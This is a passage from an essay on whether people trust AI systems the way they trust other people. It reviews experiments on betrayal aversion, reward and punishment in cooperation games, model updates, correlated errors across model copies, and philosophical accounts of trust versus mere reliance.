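Participants may not have believed that an algorithm could act out of self-interest, and may have thought the warning referred to a minor fault. If so, the result depends on what they believed about the algorithm's interests. A warning that the company behind the algorithm earned money from certain trades might have been more credible and produced a different result.

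People can also react to a product as if it could betray them. Kormylo describes a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying, while with the second the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% chose the second, although it roughly halved the risk. An airbag exists to protect people, so being killed by one may seem like a betrayal. People might react the same way to an AI security tool that deletes the files it should protect, even if they don't react that way to an algorithm that gives investment advice.

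Betrayal aversion can make stakes a misleading measure of trust, because people may demand better odds from a person than from an AI. Suppose someone needs at least a 54% chance of a good outcome to take a risk on a person, but only 32% to take it on an AI. If they take both risks, a researcher can conclude only that their estimates meet those minimums, so they may still think the AI much less likely to produce a good outcome. Generosity has the opposite effect, because it leads people to stake more on a human partner than their expectations justify. A comparison of trust in humans and machines therefore needs to control for both betrayal aversion and generosity.

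### Reputation and punishment

Most people we trust in daily life would lose something by cheating us. A dishonest plumber loses customers, and a negligent auditor may lose a licence. Berg and colleagues deliberately removed this deterrent by having strangers play anonymously and only once.

AI systems have no comparable reason to protect their reputation. A model loses nothing when a user cancels a subscription. As Buyl and colleagues note, language models also don't remember earlier sessions unless someone provides the history. Criticising a chatbot on Monday will not change how it behaves in a new session on Tuesday, unless the product saves notes or the developer retrains the model.

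The developer can lose customers, pay damages or face regulators, so reputation and punishment still matter. But they work slowly, and only if users notice failures and can trace them to the product. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people whose agents had bargained badly did not seem to notice.

Researchers have also studied how people behave when they can reward or punish a partner they believe is a machine. For *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 2,000 people to play a 20-round game in groups of four. In each round, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gained overall but the contributor lost 0.6.

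All the players were people, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. The partners' behaviour was therefore not limited by what a machine could do. Participants gave less when they believed they were playing with machines, except when they could both reward and punish other players.

| What players could do after each round | How much less they gave if they believed their partners were machines, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
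|---|---|
| Nothing, and saw only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Nothing, but saw each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish other players | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Among people who could reward but not punish, those who believed their partners were machines contributed less after receiving two or three rewards, while those who believed their partners were human kept their contributions steady. Makovi and colleagues suggest that the first group was testing how little they could contribute and still be rewarded. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this testing. The researchers found the pattern after looking at the data, so they call the explanation exploratory.

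Having both options instead of just one raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens (p = 0.025). Contributions to human partners fell by an estimated 1 token, which could be due to chance. The gap may therefore have closed partly because people gave less to humans.

The experiment shows that people respond to rewards and punishments when they believe they are dealing with machines. An employer could use such incentives to encourage staff to cooperate with an AI system. The experiment does not show that punishment would discipline the system itself, because the supposed machines were people who wanted to keep their tokens. The employer would have to change the system's behaviour some other way.

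People also earn trust by sharing, and by punishing others who don't. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* reports on experiments with 7,917 participants in which this trust was weaker when people interacted with bots. That seems reasonable if people see punishing others as a sign of character because it takes sacrifice, since a bot does not feel the loss.

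### A partner that stays the same

A good reputation is useful only if the partner still behaves much as they did when they earned it. People usually change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind a product overnight. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Suppose a developer has given an agent 200 independent tasks without a serious failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%, by the calculation in the previous section. The company that provides the agent then replaces the model, and the new one completes ten tasks without a serious failure. The upper bound based on those ten tasks alone is about 26%. The old record is still relevant if the models are similar, but the developer may have no way of knowing how similar they are.

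Outdated experience can also make people too cautious. A programmer who gave up on AI tools in early 2025, when METR found they slowed experienced developers down, would have had good reason. By early 2026, METR thought developers had probably become faster with AI, but someone who no longer used the tools would not have seen the improvement.

The learning model that Tan and colleagues fitted to trust games shows how long people might take to adjust. Suppose a user expects a system to succeed 90% of the time, but an update has reduced its success rate to 50%. With a learning rate of 0.2, the user's expectation after n rounds averages

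0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ.

It takes seven rounds to fall below 60%, or three with a learning rate of 0.4. These figures assume that the user sees every result. A user who never learns whether the answers were right would not adjust. Researchers could test this by changing a system partway through an experiment and telling only half the participants.

Copies of a model also share its faults. Kormylo reports a suggestion from earlier research that people see human errors as random but take one error by an algorithm as evidence that the whole system is flawed. This judgement may be too harsh if the algorithm's mistakes are occasional and random, but it is sensible if they have a systematic cause. If one copy of a model misreads a date format, the other copies will probably misread it too.

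This reduces the value of second opinions. Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time and settle each case by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If the reviewers are identical copies that always fail together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. If they instead share a fault that makes all three fail in 5% of cases, and make their other errors independently, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases. Adding more copies could reduce this to 5% but no lower.

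Buyl and colleagues note that developers commonly use the same model for all the agents in a group because one model is easier to manage. Users who see three agents agree may then think they have more evidence than they do.

Copies also have an advantage, because other people's experience with a particular version of a model is direct evidence about that version if they used it for similar work, whereas their experience with one plumber is little evidence about another. Testers can therefore learn about a model on behalf of millions of users.

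### From one task to another

We often judge people's ability at one task from how well they do another. A colleague who can draft a complicated contract can almost certainly summarise a simple one. This works because people usually master easier skills on the way to harder ones, and because we have a good idea of which tasks other people find easy.

How hard a task seems to a person can be a poor guide to whether an AI system will get it right, because people and AI systems don't always fail on the same tasks. In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people could correctly identify many of the photographs that the program got wrong, and the program could identify many that people got wrong. Someone who judged the program by how hard the photographs seemed to a person would have trusted it with the wrong ones.

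PsyPost's article on social games gives another example. The AI was generous and cooperative in most of the games, but in one, players succeeded by choosing the answer others were likely to choose, and the AI rarely chose it. A player who had learned from the other games to expect a good partner would have been wrong about this one.

People form broad impressions of AI systems from little evidence. Before their trust-game experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes about non-sensitive topics. Afterwards, 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent and 75% as at least somewhat conscious. When asked what had made GPT-4o seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 9% its intelligence.

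A pleasant conversation is weak evidence that a chatbot can prepare a tax return. But participants in the study did not have to rely on it for anything so difficult, and they might have been more careful if they had. In a direct test, people would see a partner's record on one task, then stake money on its success at another. Researchers would vary the partner's ability at the two tasks independently and describe the partner as either a person or an AI. If a good record on the first task raised stakes on the second equally for both kinds of partner, people would be judging AI systems as they judge each other.

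Jacovi and colleagues define trust relative to a particular contract and context, so their definition allows for a system that is more reliable in some respects than others. Miller gives the example of an air traffic system that must calculate possible collisions correctly and within a time limit. A controller may have good reason to expect the system's answers to be correct but not to expect them on time. An overall trust score, or the amount the controller would send the system in an investment game, would not show this difference.

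### Trust and mere reliance

Many philosophers think that trusting something takes more than relying on it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. She gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust, because he did not keep to his routine for their sake.

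Other philosophers base trust on obligation instead of goodwill. We might trust a judge who dislikes us to apply the law, because the judge has a duty to do so and must answer for breaking it. If a machine has no goodwill and cannot have duties, then on both accounts people can rely on it but not trust it. Irlenbusch cites a similar distinction by Duran and Pozzi, who say we can rely on something just because it has behaved regularly so far, whereas when we trust someone we often expect them to mean us well, to have obligations to us as we do to them, and to follow the same norms.

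Supporters of these accounts also worry that if we say we trust a machine, we may expect loyalty from it or blame it for harm that its makers should answer for.

Others think a functional definition is enough. On this view, a person trusts a system if they accept being vulnerable to what it does because they expect it to do something that matters to them. Jacovi and colleagues define trust in AI in roughly this way, and Irlenbusch uses the word for reliance under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. The functional definition fits much of our trust in strangers and institutions, such as when we deposit money in a bank without any opinion about whether its staff wish us well.

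A defender of Baier could reply that bank customers actually trust the people who run and regulate the bank. This suggests a third position, that people who seem to trust an AI system are trusting its developer. Developers can have goodwill and obligations, and can be blamed, so this position keeps Baier's distinction while explaining why it seems natural to talk about trusting AI.

However, a user's trust in the developer can differ from their reliance on the model. An honest and careful company may release a model that does things nobody at the company intended. A user may distrust a company's motives but have good reason to let its model correct spelling.

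The experiments on betrayal are relevant to this dispute but cannot settle it. In Kormylo's first experiment, a warning about self-interest made people more concerned about being misled and betrayed when it was about the human expert, but not when it was about the algorithm. This fits Baier's view that only some kinds of reliance can end in betrayal. But Kormylo also cites research in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew computers have no intentions, and the airbag study suggests that people can feel betrayed by an object.

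Someone who agrees with Baier can say that these people are making a mistake, like a driver who gets angry with a car. A supporter of the functional view can reply that a theory of trust should describe how people actually treat machines. Experiments can show which attitudes people have towards AI systems, but not which are appropriate.

Researchers can still find out what people's reliance depends on. They could give everyone the same model but vary the company's name and whether it would pay for any harm. Since the model would be equally accurate for everyone, greater reliance when the company was liable would reflect people's view of the company or the smaller loss they faced. Promising another group the same compensation from an unrelated insurer would help separate the two explanations.

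### Methods that carry over

Paying participants according to their decisions works equally well when the partner is an AI. It makes participants vulnerable because they care about money, even if the AI does not. Researchers only need to decide who receives the AI's share and tell participants who that is.

Random assignment also carries over, because it balances the differences between participants whether their partner is a person or a machine. With software, researchers can improve on experiments between people by holding the partner's behaviour constant. Kormylo put the same algorithm behind both experts, while Schniter and colleagues based their robots' decisions on what people had done, and Delle Foglie and colleagues did the same with their machine. This need not involve deception. Kormylo used none, whereas Makovi and colleagues falsely told some people that their partners were machines.

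Experiments with AI systems still need control conditions, with some additions. The dictator game still measures generosity, provided that participants know who benefits from it. A lottery with the same odds still separates attitudes to the partner from attitudes to risk. Kormylo's warning about accidental errors is a useful third control because it helps researchers tell whether people object specifically to self-interest or to any chance of bad advice.

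Learning from feedback may carry over most easily, since people can learn how often a partner succeeds without having to guess its motives. Feedback made participants wary of the unreliable chatbot in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But what people learn from feedback applies only to the model version and task it was about, so an experiment on a deployed system should record the version and repeat the feedback after each update.
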